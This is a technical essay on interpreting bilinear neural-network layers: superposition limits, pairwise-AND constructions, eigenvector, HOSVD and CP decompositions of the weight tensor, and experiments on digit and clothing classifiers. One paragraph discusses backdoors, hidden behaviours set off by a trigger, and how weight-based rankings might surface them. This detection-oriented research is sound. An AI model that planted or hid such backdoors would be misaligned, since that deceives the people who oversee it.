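Quadratic readers can read out at most five features in two dimensions. Suppose that each of n features has a reader that gives 1 when that feature alone is active, and 0 when another feature alone is active or when none is. No reader can be a weighted sum of the others, because the others all give 0 when its feature alone is active, so the n readers are linearly independent.

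A quadratic function of d inputs that is 0 at the origin has d linear coefficients and d(d + 1)/2 quadratic ones, so there can be at most d(d + 3)/2 independent readers. Almost any choice of that many directions reaches this limit. Without biases, the linear terms disappear and the limit is d(d + 1)/2. In two dimensions that allows three features, for example at 120° to each other. The reader for the feature along the x-axis is then (3x² − y²)/3, which is 0 on the other two.

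In 512 dimensions, the limits are 131,840 with biases and 131,328 without, far more than the 2,048 directions in Pearce and colleagues' dictionaries. But the limits assume that only one feature is active at a time, and those dictionaries use 30 at once.

As a rough comparison, suppose that the 2,048 features have random directions of length 1 and that 30 are active with strength 1. The dot product z of x with an absent feature's direction then has a typical size of √(30/512), or about 0.24, so its square is about 0.06 on average. Because squares are never negative, these errors don't cancel, and z² adds up to about 118 over the 2,018 absent features, compared with 32 over the active ones. With 2·ReLU(z − 0.5) in place of z², the totals are about 7 for the absent features and 30 for the active ones. A bias could subtract the average error from the squares, but the right amount to subtract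 depends on how many features are active. A better-chosen quadratic would presumably improve on the plain square, but it would still have to trade some errors against others, whereas the ReLU removes most of them.

### Features with opposite directions

A bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for an input and its negative, so it can't separate two features stored in opposite directions, the arrangement that the ReLU toy model learns first. With biases, the layer can compute (x² + x)/2, which is 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1. Two features can therefore fit into one dimension, the maximum that the formula d(d + 3)/2 allows for d = 1.

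Another feature can act as a bias if it is always active. If its direction is c, the layer receives c + d or c − d instead of d or −d. The outputs for these two inputs differ by 4cᵀQd, which is generally not zero. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a vector that already contains many other features, so the loss of sign information may be smaller than the algebra for a single layer suggests.

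A bilinear layer can write opposite output directions with fewer hidden units than a ReLU layer. A bilinear unit multiplies one column of P by (w·x)(v·x), which can be positive or negative, whereas a ReLU unit can only multiply its column by zero or a positive number. One bilinear unit can therefore write a vector for one property and the negative of that vector for another, provided the two properties never occur together. A ReLU layer needs two units for this. All the gated layers can do the same as bilinear layers, because their factor Wx can take either sign. Elementwise GELU and Swish units can output only small negative values, no lower than about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for Swish.

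This may suit language, which has many mutually exclusive properties, such as a noun being singular or plural. It also means that anyone labeling a hidden unit by the vector it writes has to work out two meanings.

### Computing many functions at once

A layer has to combine features as well as read them, and an AND gate shows how interference affects this. Without interference, when a and b are each 0 or 1, the ReLU unit ReLU(a + b − 1) and the product ab give the same answers. If a = 1 and b is absent but reads 0.1 because of interference, both give 0.1 instead of 0. Lowering the ReLU unit's bias to −1.2 removes this error and still gives 0.8 when both inputs are 1, but the product has no such adjustment.

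Whatever its nonlinearity, a layer needs at least n hidden units to compute n linearly independent functions exactly, each as a linear combination of those units. With fewer units, its outputs must contain some error, and theorems on the subject establish how large that error has to be.

Hänni and colleagues study a task called Universal AND, in which a layer must compute the AND of every pair of m binary features, at most s of which are active. An AND counts as computed if a fixed linear combination of the hidden units is within ε of it on every allowed input. The obvious solution uses one ReLU unit for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Another solution uses fewer units by connecting each one to a random subset of the features, with a bias of −1, so that it responds when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of two features, we average all the units connected to both.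 Other active features cause false responses in some of these units, but few features are active, so the average stays close to the right answer.

For fixed s and ε, the number of units in this solution grows only as a power of log m, but the result describes very large networks. In the proof sketch, the width is proportional to log⁸m/ε². If the unstated constant is 1, then 1,000 features need over 5 million units even with ε = 1, an error as large as the signal. Using one unit for each pair of features would take 499,500 units.

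This version assumes that the input features are not in superposition. When they are, the abstract gives a width of m^(2/3), up to powers of log m, while the theorem in the text gives √m/ε². Both widths are much smaller than the number of pairs. Hänni and colleagues also prove that wide ReLU layers with random, untrained weights approximately compute all the ANDs. They conclude that finding a concept in a network's activations is weak evidence that the network uses it.

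### The same task with quadratic units

The idea behind the proof for random ReLU layers comes from units that square their inputs. Hänni and colleagues assert that the quadratic version works but do not give the argument. A simple case, in which the inputs are not in superposition, is easy to check.

Let hidden unit i compute (Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ)², where bⱼ is 0 or 1 and each weight wᵢⱼ is 1 or −1 at random. This is a bilinear unit whose two factors are equal. Since bⱼ² = bⱼ, it expands to

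Σⱼ bⱼ + 2 Σⱼ<ₗ wᵢⱼwᵢₗ bⱼbₗ.

To read the AND of features 1 and 2, we multiply unit i by wᵢ₁wᵢ₂/2 and average over all units. The term for this pair becomes exactly b₁b₂, because (wᵢ₁wᵢ₂)² = 1. Every other term keeps a random sign and nearly averages out. With 10,000 features, three of them active, and 20,000 hidden units, the typical error is about 0.016. The largest error among the nearly 50 million pairs is roughly 0.09 for a given input. So a bilinear layer can compute many more functions than it has hidden units without using a threshold.

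The example also shows how superposition could hinder weight-based interpretability. The interaction matrix for this AND has two entries of ½, for features 1 and 2, and random entries with a typical size of 0.0035 almost everywhere else. If we know the features, we can find the AND easily, because the largest false entry is only about 0.02. But the two correct entries are among 100 million and supply about 0.04% of the sum of squares, so a method that searches for the parts of Q that account for most of its size would find interference. Trained weights may not resemble random ones. How closely they do must be measured, and the usefulness of the exact formula in practice depends on it.

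Hänni and colleagues mention one other quadratic model, by Scherlis and colleagues in 2022, in which a few squaring units approximately compute degree-two polynomials. The model's features decline in importance, and its inputs are not in superposition.

### Errors over several layers

ReLU has a clearer advantage in deep networks. If each layer computes ANDs with small errors, those errors can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the computing layers with correction layers, which combine ReLUs into a staircase function that rounds any value within ⅓ of a small whole number to that number. With these correction layers, a network of width about m^(2/3)s² can imitate a circuit with m gates per layer and depth polynomial in m, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

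A single quadratic can't correct errors around both 0 and 1, because its slope is zero at only one point. Squaring, for example, shrinks an error near 0 (0.1 becomes 0.01) but enlarges one near 1 (0.9 becomes 0.81). If one bilinear layer computes y = x² and a second computes y(2 − y), the result is 2x² − x⁴, which is flat at both 0 and 1. It turns 0.1 into about 0.02, and both 0.9 and 1.1 into about 0.96. It fails for larger errors (1.5 becomes −0.56), whereas the ReLU staircase is flat over whole intervals.

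This calculation corrects one value at a time, using one hidden unit per value. The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues handles up to about d^1.5 features with d units. The calculation doesn't show whether bilinear layers could match that.

### A limit that applies to every nonlinearity

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) ask how small such a layer can be. The network must compute a given list of m′ ANDs, each of two features, and for every such list there must be parameters that work. Different lists need different parameters, so the parameters must contain enough information to identify the list.

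With 1,000 features there are 499,500 possible pairs, so each AND on the list takes about 19 bits to specify, and a list of 1,000 takes about 19,000 bits. In general, the parameters need at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits. For a network made of n × n matrices with a fixed number of bits per parameter, n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′). So n units can compute at most about n²/log n such functions, although n dimensions can represent exponentially many features. Apollo Research reaches a compatible conclusion about packing many small networks into a large one, finding that how many fit depends on their total number of parameters, not neurons.

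The counting argument makes no assumption about the nonlinearity, so it also applies to bilinear layers. Adler and Shavit come close to the limit with an error-free ReLU network that has about √m′ log m′ units and a fixed number of layers. Its inputs, hidden units and outputs are all in superposition. The construction assumes binary features with at most two active at once. If more can be active, the network's size grows exponentially with their number, and for 30 active features that factor alone is about a billion.

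They conclude that other activations, including quadratic ones, "cannot yield much benefit for the problems studied here". So quadratic units can't do much better than ReLU units on this task, but they might do worse. The ReLU construction relies at every stage on thresholds that set small noise to exactly 0, and a bilinear network would have to control the noise by other means.

### Evidence from trained networks

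These constructions use hand-chosen or random weights, and trained networks may work differently. Adler and Shavit report that later work by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found one of their techniques in small networks trained in the usual way. In this technique, the two inputs of an AND feed the same random set of hidden units, and each AND has its own set.

In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a model that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces its better-than-expected loss to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets. Without the mixing, the advantage vanished. *Compressed Computation* (2025) uses a one-layer ReLU model for Universal AND, but gives it the features separately rather than in superposition.

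All of these toy models have ReLU units, and Elhage and colleagues compared ReLU only with a linear network. We therefore can't learn from them whether training would produce less superposition in a bilinear layer than in a ReLU layer, or only a different kind. A fair test would train both layers on the same features, with the same number of parameters, and vary how many features are active at once. For the bilinear layer, measuring interference in the interaction matrices would be better than counting polysemantic hidden units, because the units depend partly on how the weights are factored.

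### A few primitives for many features

Sharkey hopes that small sets of modifier and default features, one set for each factor of the layer, can generate a very large number of output features. A thousand features of each kind give a million pairwise products, and when several of each are active at once, the output is the sum of the products for each active pair. Understanding the 2,000 features and how they multiply would be enough to understand their combinations.

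Adler and Shavit's limit does not necessarily rule out this hope. They found that a layer can compute only about n²/log n functions from an arbitrary list, but the limit comes from the information needed to specify the list. All the pairwise ANDs of m features need no list, which is why Hänni and colleagues can compute them with so few units. A layer could therefore produce a very large number of features if they follow a simple rule, and primitives would explain those features. Features that follow no rule have to be learned separately. There can't be exponentially many of them, but there can be far too many to study one by one. The hope depends on which kind language models mostly use, and we can't determine that from the algebra.

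Sharkey also suggests, in a footnote, a way to control superposition during training. The modifier becomes 1 + Wx, with a penalty that keeps Wx small, so the layer computes

P((1 + Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) = PVx + P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)).

This is a linear layer plus a small bilinear correction. Sharkey says that varying the strength of the penalty and measuring performance would directly test how much of the performance is due to superposition. He also lists stricter variants: a penalty on the absolute values of Wx, a low-rank W, or rounding Wx to a few allowed values. He did not test any of them.

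This proposal has two problems. Making Wx small weakens every interaction between features, whether or not the features overlap. A network with no superposition would also perform worse if it could no longer compute ANDs, so a drop in performance wouldn't show that superposition was responsible.

The network can also get round the penalty. For any small number δ,

(1 + δ w·x)(v·x)/(2δ) − (1 − δ w·x)(v·x)/(2δ) = (w·x)(v·x).

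Two hidden units with nearly constant modifiers thus reproduce an ordinary bilinear unit at full strength if V or P has large enough weights, so the penalty would have to cover those matrices as well. Rounding Wx to a few values looks more promising because it limits how much information the modifier can carry, but it would also turn the layer into a step function, which has no exact interaction matrix.

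## Decomposing the weights into eigenvectors and other parts

The bilinear tensor describes a layer exactly, but its 134 million entries are too many to read one by one, so we have to break it into simpler parts. Pearce and colleagues choose the method based on what they already know. If they have meaningful features for both the input and the output, they rewrite the tensor in terms of those features. If they have only output directions, they compute the eigenvectors of each interaction matrix. If they have neither, they apply a singular value decomposition to the whole tensor.

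### Rewriting the tensor in terms of features

Sparse autoencoders can supply the features. An autoencoder has two directions for each feature: an encoder direction, which it uses to measure how active the feature is, and a decoder direction, which it adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. Let dᵢ be the decoder directions of the input features, and let Qₖ be the interaction matrix for the encoder direction of output feature k. The rewritten tensor has the entries

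b̃ₖᵢⱼ = dᵢᵀQₖdⱼ,

and the strength of output feature k is ReLU(Σᵢ Σⱼ b̃ₖᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ), where aᵢ is the strength of input feature i. The ReLU belongs to the autoencoder, not to the layer. This is the most readable of the three forms, because each entry connects two input properties that already have labels to an output property that has one.

The formula is exact only for inputs that the dictionary reconstructs perfectly. The part of the input that the dictionary misses also interacts with itself and with every active feature. Pearce and colleagues trained autoencoders on the output of one MLP layer, with a normalised squared error of about 0.15. An error of that size in an input dictionary would leave out many interactions. Their autoencoders also keep only the 30 strongest features instead of applying a ReLU, so whether a feature is active depends on the strengths of all the others, and the tensor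 doesn't include this comparison.

### Eigenvectors of an interaction matrix

The eigenvector method needs only an output direction. In a classifier, this can be the direction that raises the score of one class. In deeper networks it can be an autoencoder feature or a direction that a later layer reads. Each output direction has an interaction matrix Q, and an eigenvector of Q is a direction v that Q rescales without turning, so that Qv = λv for some number λ, the eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix with d rows has d eigenvectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and

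Q = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, so xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)².

To compute the output, we take the dot product of the input with each eigenvector, square it, multiply it by the eigenvalue, and add up the results. There are no cross terms between different eigenvectors, so for a layer of width 512, this replaces 131,328 pairwise interactions with 512 squares. The amount of information stays the same, since each eigenvector has 512 entries, but we can now rank the parts by the absolute value of their eigenvalues. Eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues can only raise the output, and those with negative eigenvalues can only lower it.

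The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, because (−v·x)² = (v·x)². If we plot an eigenvector as an image with positive entries in blue and negative entries in red, swapping the colours doesn't change the squared term. An input that overlaps strongly with the blue regions or the red regions produces a large square, but one that overlaps equally with both produces zero, because the two contributions cancel before squaring. Pearce and colleagues compare this to an XOR gate. In their earlier paper, they choose the sign that makes the positive part resemble the inputs with the highest activations, but this is only a display convention.

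With biases, the input x has a constant 1 appended to it, so the eigenvector has an extra entry c and the square becomes (c + v·x)². Flipping the signs of v and c together still leaves the square unchanged.

### A hidden unit as two squares

A single hidden unit (w·x)(v·x) shows what eigenvalues look like in practice. Its interaction matrix is ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ), which has at most two nonzero eigenvalues:

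(w·v + |w||v|)/2 and (w·v − |w||v|)/2.

The eigenvectors point along w/|w| + v/|v| and w/|w| − v/|v|. If w = v, the unit computes a square, and its only nonzero eigenvalue is |w|². If w and v are orthogonal, the nonzero eigenvalues have equal size and opposite signs, |w||v|/2 and −|w||v|/2.

For x₁x₂, the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The dot products of the input (3, 2) with these eigenvectors are 5/√2 and 1/√2, and their squares are 12.5 and 0.5. The output is ½ · 12.5 − ½ · 0.5 = 6, which is 3 × 2.

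Someone who sees only the eigenvectors has to recognise that the sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂ together make an AND gate. The conversion back is simple if there are only two of them, since

λp² − μq² = (√λ p + √μ q)(√λ p − √μ q)

for positive λ and μ. With several positive and several negative eigenvalues, there are many ways to pair them up, and the spectrum (the list of eigenvalues) doesn't show which pairs belong together.

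Equal eigenvalues cause a further ambiguity. The function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ has the eigenvalues ½, ½, −½ and −½. For the two positive ones, we can use the eigenvectors (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2, which keep the two products separate. We could equally use (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, which mix them. Exact ties are unlikely in trained weights, but if two eigenvalues are close, a small change in the weights can rotate their eigenvectors by a large angle.

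### Keeping the largest eigenvalues

Researchers truncate the sum, keeping only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. The truncated sum is closer to Q than any other matrix of the same rank, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. When Pearce and colleagues kept only ten eigenvectors per digit in a classifier of handwritten digits, its accuracy fell by less than 1%.

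The weights alone also bound the error from discarding eigenvectors. If μ is the largest absolute value among the discarded eigenvalues, the truncated output is wrong by at most μ|x|² for any input x, because the squared dot products (vᵢ·x)² add up to at most |x|². Pearce and colleagues hope to prove bounds on what a layer can do by making similar use of the parts of the weights that an explanation leaves out. The bound may be loose. With μ = 0.01 and |x| = 10, it allows an error of 1, which may be as large as the output.

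Some interaction matrices may need many eigenvectors. One hidden unit contributes at most two nonzero eigenvalues, but an interaction matrix in a layer with 2,048 hidden units and 512 inputs can easily have 512. Truncation can also remove one of two eigenvectors that are both needed to compute a function. If we keep only the eigenvector of x₁x₂ with a positive eigenvalue, the function becomes (x₁ + x₂)²/4, which still gives 1 when both inputs are 1 but gives 0.25 instead of 0 when one input is 1 and the other is 0.

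Interference makes it harder to decide which eigenvalues are large. In the earlier example of an AND hidden among random entries, independent entries of the same size would produce thousands of eigenvalues spread between about −0.7 and 0.7. The AND's eigenvalues, which are ½ and −½ without interference, would hardly stand out. It therefore makes sense to compare a spectrum with that of a random symmetric matrix whose entries have the same standard deviation, as Pearce and colleagues do for one feature of a language model.

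### Starting without any features

Eigenvectors don't show which output directions deserve attention, or whether two outputs share a computation. For this, Sharkey suggested a higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD), which works on the whole tensor. Pearce and colleagues use its simplest form. They flatten each output's interaction matrix into one long row and stack the rows, so that a tensor with 512 outputs and 512 inputs becomes a matrix with 512 rows and 262,144 columns. An ordinary singular value decomposition then gives

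B = σ₁ u₁ ⊗ R₁ + σ₂ u₂ ⊗ R₂ + …,

where each uᵢ is an output direction, each Rᵢ is a symmetric interaction matrix, and u ⊗ R means that the layer writes xᵀRx along u. The number σᵢ measures the strength of the term. Among all output directions of length 1, u₁ is the one whose interaction matrix has the largest sum of squared entries. Each Rᵢ can then be broken down into eigenvectors as before.

Suppose a layer has outputs y₁ = x₁x₂ + x₃² and y₂ = x₁x₂ − x₃². Decomposing each output separately into eigenvectors gives three parts for y₁ and three for y₂. HOSVD gives only the two computations that the outputs share: x₃², with output direction (1, −1)/√2 and strength √2, and x₁x₂, with output direction (1, 1)/√2 and strength 1.

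The example works because the two computations write in orthogonal directions. HOSVD requires all the uᵢ to be orthogonal to each other, and likewise the matrices Rᵢ when flattened. Pearce and colleagues report that on handwritten digits, HOSVD's results were not particularly easier to interpret than those for individual digits. They expect it to be more useful when there are many outputs.

A full HOSVD would flatten the tensor along each of its three axes. The result is a kind of Tucker decomposition, which *Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes as a smaller core tensor with a matrix attached to each axis. Every input direction can interact with every other in the core, so the terms would still contain cross-interactions without the eigenvector step.

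### Memory and time

The computing resources needed depend mainly on whether we decompose the weights for one output at a time or for all outputs at once. These rough estimates compare a layer of width 512, which has 2,048 hidden units and 2,048 features in each dictionary, with a layer of width 4,096, which has 16,384 of each. They assume four bytes per number.

| Method | Memory, width 512 | Multiplications, width 512 | Memory, width 4,096 | Multiplications, width 4,096 |
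|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvectors, one output direction | 1 MB | 2 billion | 67 MB | 1 trillion |
| Feature interactions, one output feature | 17 MB | 3 billion | 1.1 GB | 2 trillion |
| Feature interactions, all output features | 34 GB | 7 trillion | 18 TB | 27,000 trillion |
| HOSVD by flattening the tensor | 0.5 GB | 340 billion | 275 GB | 1,400 trillion |
| HOSVD output directions, computed from W, V and P | 50 MB | 9 billion | 3 GB | 5 trillion |

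Computing the eigenvectors for one output direction takes seconds on ordinary hardware, even at width 4,096, but the number of outputs is a larger problem. At five seconds each, a dictionary of a million output features would take one machine about two months, though the work is easy to split across machines. Storing every eigenvector of every output takes as much memory as the full tensor, but keeping only ten per output at width 4,096 takes less than the layer's own weights.

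The method in the last row of the table avoids building the tensor. To find the directions uᵢ, we need only the overlap between the interaction matrices of each pair of outputs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* calculates such overlaps by combining products like WWᵀ, VVᵀ and WVᵀ entry by entry and multiplying by P on both sides. It uses them to compare two layers, but the same calculation works for comparing a layer with itself.

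*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for stacks of bilinear layers. Its running time per layer grows with the fourth power of the width, so an eightfold increase in width, from 512 to 4,096, would multiply that time by 4,096.

### Orthogonal eigenvectors and overlapping features

The eigenvectors of one output must be orthogonal, but features need not be. Suppose a layer computes (d₁·x)² + (d₂·x)², where the features d₁ and d₂ are unit vectors 60° apart. The eigenvectors then point along d₁ + d₂, with eigenvalue 1.5, and d₁ − d₂, with eigenvalue 0.5, and neither is a feature. Keeping only the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue would leave a function that responds equally to both features.

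Superposition makes it harder to recover features from eigenvectors. If one output of a layer is the sum of the squared dot products of the input x with five unit vectors that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, it equals 2.5|x|². Every direction in the plane is then an eigenvector of the output's interaction matrix, with eigenvalue 2.5. No other decomposition of this matrix could recover the five features, because a square or a regular heptagon would give the same function up to a constant factor. The features could still be recoverable from the layer's other outputs. If each feature had its own output, each interaction matrix would have a single nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector would be the feature.

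The orthogonality constraint therefore applies only to features that contribute to the same output. Pearce and colleagues point out that eigenvectors for different outputs can overlap, so a whole layer can have far more eigenvectors than dimensions. They expect orthogonality to be a problem mainly for outputs with many large eigenvalues. There, a feature might be split among several eigenvectors, or an eigenvector might make sense only together with others that tend to be active with it. They propose studying which eigenvectors occur together, or applying sparse dictionary learning to the tensor itself so that the parts need not be orthogonal, but they tried neither.

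### Large eigenvalues and real inputs

An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue contributes little if the inputs have only small components along it. On average over a data set, an eigenvector contributes its eigenvalue times the mean of (v·x)². An eigenvalue of 10 with a mean square of 0.001 contributes 0.01, while an eigenvalue of 1 with a mean square of 1 contributes 1. Sharkey warned in his original proposal that the strongest directions in a layer's output depend on the inputs as well as the weights.

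Ranking eigenvectors by eigenvalue also relies on assumptions about the data. If the input entries were independent standard normal variables, the variance of xᵀQx would be 2Σλᵢ², so each eigenvector would contribute to the variance in proportion to its squared eigenvalue. But real activations are stronger in some directions than in others. If we rescale one input coordinate and adjust the weights to compensate, the network computes the same function, but the eigenvalues and eigenvectors change.

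One remedy is to rescale the input so that its mean square is the same in every direction, then decompose the correspondingly adjusted interaction matrix. The decomposition would remain exact and would need only the average products of pairs of input entries, not individual examples. Dooms and colleagues describe including the data set in the decomposition as ongoing work. In an earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues ordered the displayed eigenvectors by mean activation, which favoured eigenvectors that look like complete images.

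But ignoring the data can also be an advantage. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* aims for a measure that can rule out backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a specific trigger sets off. A backdoor contributes little on ordinary inputs, so a ranking by average contribution would place it near the bottom. Which ranking is better depends on whether we want to explain a model's usual behaviour or look for unusual behaviour. When looking for unusual behaviour, it may help to have a list of eigenvectors that have large eigenvalues but that the data seldom activate.

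### Eigenvectors with more than one meaning

An eigenvector doesn't necessarily represent a single feature. Because the input's projection onto it is squared, its positive and negative directions affect the output in the same way and can represent different features. In a digit classifier, Pearce and colleagues found an eigenvector for the digit 1 whose two directions represent strokes with different slopes.

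Training is more likely to merge meanings further when features are sparse. Suppose four orthogonal features d₁ to d₄ should each produce an output of 1, and no two of them ever occur together. A layer could use four squares, one per feature, or the single eigenvector (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄)/2 with eigenvalue 4, which gives 4 × (½)² = 1 for each feature alone. The two solutions differ only when features occur together, which never happens in training. For two features, the four squares would give 2 and the single eigenvector would give 4. Pearce and colleagues describe a similar case, in which handwritten digits occupy only one quadrant of an image at a time. They would expect eigenvectors that contain a separate pattern for each quadrant.

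They also expect this in language models, where most features are absent most of the time, and conclude that eigenvectors alone will not be enough. Combining them with dictionary features could help. The dot product of a known feature with an eigenvector measures how much the feature contributes to that eigenvector's squared term, and the features don't have to be orthogonal or match the eigenvectors one to one. An eigenvector with four meanings is still an exact part of the computation, and it shows what the layer would do if the four features occurred together.

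### Rank-one terms

The canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition drops the requirement of orthogonality. It writes a tensor as a sum of rank-one terms, each the product of one vector for each axis. For a bilinear layer this is

B = Σₐ pₐ ⊗ wₐ ⊗ vₐ,

where pₐ is a column of P and wₐ and vₐ are rows of W and V. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* points out that the trained matrices already are such a decomposition, with one term per hidden unit. The eigenvectors of all outputs together give another, which Pearce and colleagues write out in full, but it can have as many as 512 × 512 terms in a layer that needs only 2,048.

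So the question is whether the trained terms are the only possible ones or just one choice among many. For a single output, there are infinitely many choices. For example,

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = x₁(x₂ + x₄) + (x₃ − x₁)x₄,

so two different pairs of hidden units compute the same function. Even x₁x₂ alone is a difference of squares in infinitely many ways, ¼(sx₁ + x₂/s)² − ¼(sx₁ − x₂/s)² for any nonzero s, and only s = ±1 makes the two directions orthogonal. Orthogonality limits what eigenvectors can represent, but it also makes them almost unique.

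Several outputs can make the terms unique without it. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* gives the standard test, Kruskal's condition. The k-rank of a set of vectors is the largest k such that any k of them are linearly independent. A decomposition of a three-way tensor into R terms is unique, apart from the order of the terms and the scaling of the vectors within them, if

k(P) + k(W) + k(V) ≥ 2R + 2.

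If the products x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ go to different outputs, all three k-ranks are 2 and the condition holds, since 6 ≥ 6. If both products go to the same output, k(P) is 1 and the condition fails. It must fail in this case because the two pairs of hidden units above give the same tensor.

Kruskal's condition doesn't cover layers of the usual shape. Vectors with 512 entries have a k-rank of at most 512, so the three k-ranks sum to at most 1,536, while 2,048 hidden units require 4,098. The condition can therefore guarantee a unique decomposition only for layers with at most 767 hidden units. A larger layer's decomposition may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A second difficulty is that the condition applies to the tensor before symmetrising, and the layer's function doesn't determine that tensor.

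Finding a better CP decomposition is also hard in general. The smallest number of terms that reproduces a tensor exactly is its CP rank, and computing it is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. For a fixed number of terms, a best approximation may not exist, because the fit can keep improving while two terms grow without limit and almost cancel. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* notes that this problem isn't confined to rare tensors, and that researchers often add constraints such as sparsity, non-negativity or orthogonality to keep the calculation stable. A truncated eigendecomposition, by contrast, always exists, and standard software can compute it.

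Uniqueness would not make the terms meaningful either. In the earlier construction that computes nearly 50 million ANDs with 20,000 hidden units, each unit squares a random combination of features. Even if no other set of 20,000 or fewer terms gave the same tensor, none of these terms would be an AND. A decomposition into ANDs would need many more terms than the layer has hidden units, and neither Kruskal's condition nor a search for the fewest terms would lead to it.

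## What the decomposition shows in image classifiers and toy tasks

The eigenvector method is easiest to try on small image classifiers, because each output has a name and we can draw each eigenvector as an image. Pearce and colleagues used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), two standard data sets with ten classes each.

### Strokes and edges

Their network has three parts. An embedding matrix E maps the pixels of an image x to a shorter vector, a bilinear layer without biases transforms that vector, and a classification head computes a score for each class. Each class's row in the head serves as an output direction, with its own eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors vᵢ. The score for the class is

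Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·Ex)² = Σᵢ λᵢ((Eᵀvᵢ)·x)².

The vector Eᵀvᵢ has one entry per pixel, and this is the image that Pearce and colleagues display.

Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit differ noticeably from zero. The top positive eigenvector for a digit usually shows either a curve typical of that digit or something like the whole digit. For 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the top horizontal stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. Negative eigenvectors tend to show strokes that would turn the digit into another one. For example, the first negative eigenvector for 4 shows a stroke that would make it a 9.

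The Fashion-MNIST eigenvectors look more like edge detectors. For trousers, one important edge is the gap between the legs. An eigenvector with a positive strip next to a negative one can detect such an edge, because their contributions cancel unless the image is brighter under one strip than the other.

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to explain individual predictions. One badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the network classified it correctly only because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 much less than the scores for 6 and 8. The network also mistook a 2 for a 7 because the 2 had an unusually horizontal top stroke and an unusually steep slanted stroke.

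Looking at a single eigenvector can give the wrong idea of what the network counts as a given digit, though. In an earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues found that the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector detects a horizontal line in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, so they expect the two eigenvectors' contributions to cancel for a 4.

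HOSVD can also find directions without class labels. The strongest direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. The second separated digits by which way their top stroke slants. Both distinctions are sensible, but weaker directions were harder to describe.

### Agreement between runs, and truncation

If the eigenvectors were accidents of training, networks trained from different random starting points would have different ones. Pearce and colleagues trained five networks of each size and compared eigenvectors of the same rank. The top eigenvectors had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the size of the network, and larger networks generally agreed more. (A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means orthogonal directions.)

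For comparison, two random directions among the 784 pixels of an MNIST image typically have a similarity of about 0.04. The similarity between eigenvectors for different digits would be a better baseline, because any two pictures made of strokes in the middle of the image overlap more than random directions do. Similarities were also lower between networks of different sizes. In the earlier paper, the best matches between networks of width 30 and width 300 had similarities of only 0.5 to 0.6, although the pictures could still look alike.

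Pearce and colleagues report that keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered classification accuracy by 0.01%, or one image in 10,000. The earlier paper, which used different training settings, reported a larger loss of up to 1% with ten eigenvectors. Both figures are for accuracy on ordinary test images, which depends only on which class has the highest score. The discarded eigenvectors could still change the scores considerably, or matter for unusual images.

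### How regularisation changes the pictures

The clean pictures come from networks trained with regularisation, which discourages overfitting. Without it, the top eigenvectors have large values at a few pixels near the border. Digits rarely have ink there, so a large weight on one of these pixels raises the loss on very few training images, and the network can use it to fit a few outliers.

Adding Gaussian noise to the input images removes these patterns. The noise makes every pixel vary, so a weight on an uninformative pixel disturbs the output in every example. The standard noise norm was 0.5, compared with about 0.3 for an average digit, but the digits remain recognisable because the noise is spread over the whole image.

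Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each training step, mainly affects the eigenvalues. It removes the long tail of small ones, leaving fewer eigenvectors to examine. To measure this, Pearce and colleagues use

(Σ|λᵢ|)² / Σλᵢ²,

which equals k if there are k nonzero eigenvalues of equal size. For the eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1 it gives 36/18 = 2. They apply the same formula to the entries of an eigenvector to estimate how many pixels it uses.

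By this measure, input noise concentrates each eigenvector on fewer pixels but increases the number of important eigenvectors, while weight decay reduces that number. The main text of the same paper instead states that noise lowers the rank of the spectrum, but the appendix is better evidence because it contains the measurements.

The two papers also report different effects of weight decay. In the later one it had no significant effect on the eigenvectors, but in the earlier one it made the pictures less grainy. The earlier experiments added noise to the input of every layer as well as to the image. This noise alone raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%, while weight decay lowered accuracy, and using both left it the same as with no regularisation.

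Other common techniques did not help as much:

- Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had little effect even at rates above 0.5.
- Noise that turns scattered pixels black or white gave lower accuracy and less readable eigenvectors than Gaussian noise, and smooth patches of noise did not fix the overfitting at all.
- Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels made the patterns smoother, but repeated them at several positions and so increased the number of important eigenvectors. It did not stop overfitting near the border. Neither did rotating or blurring the images.

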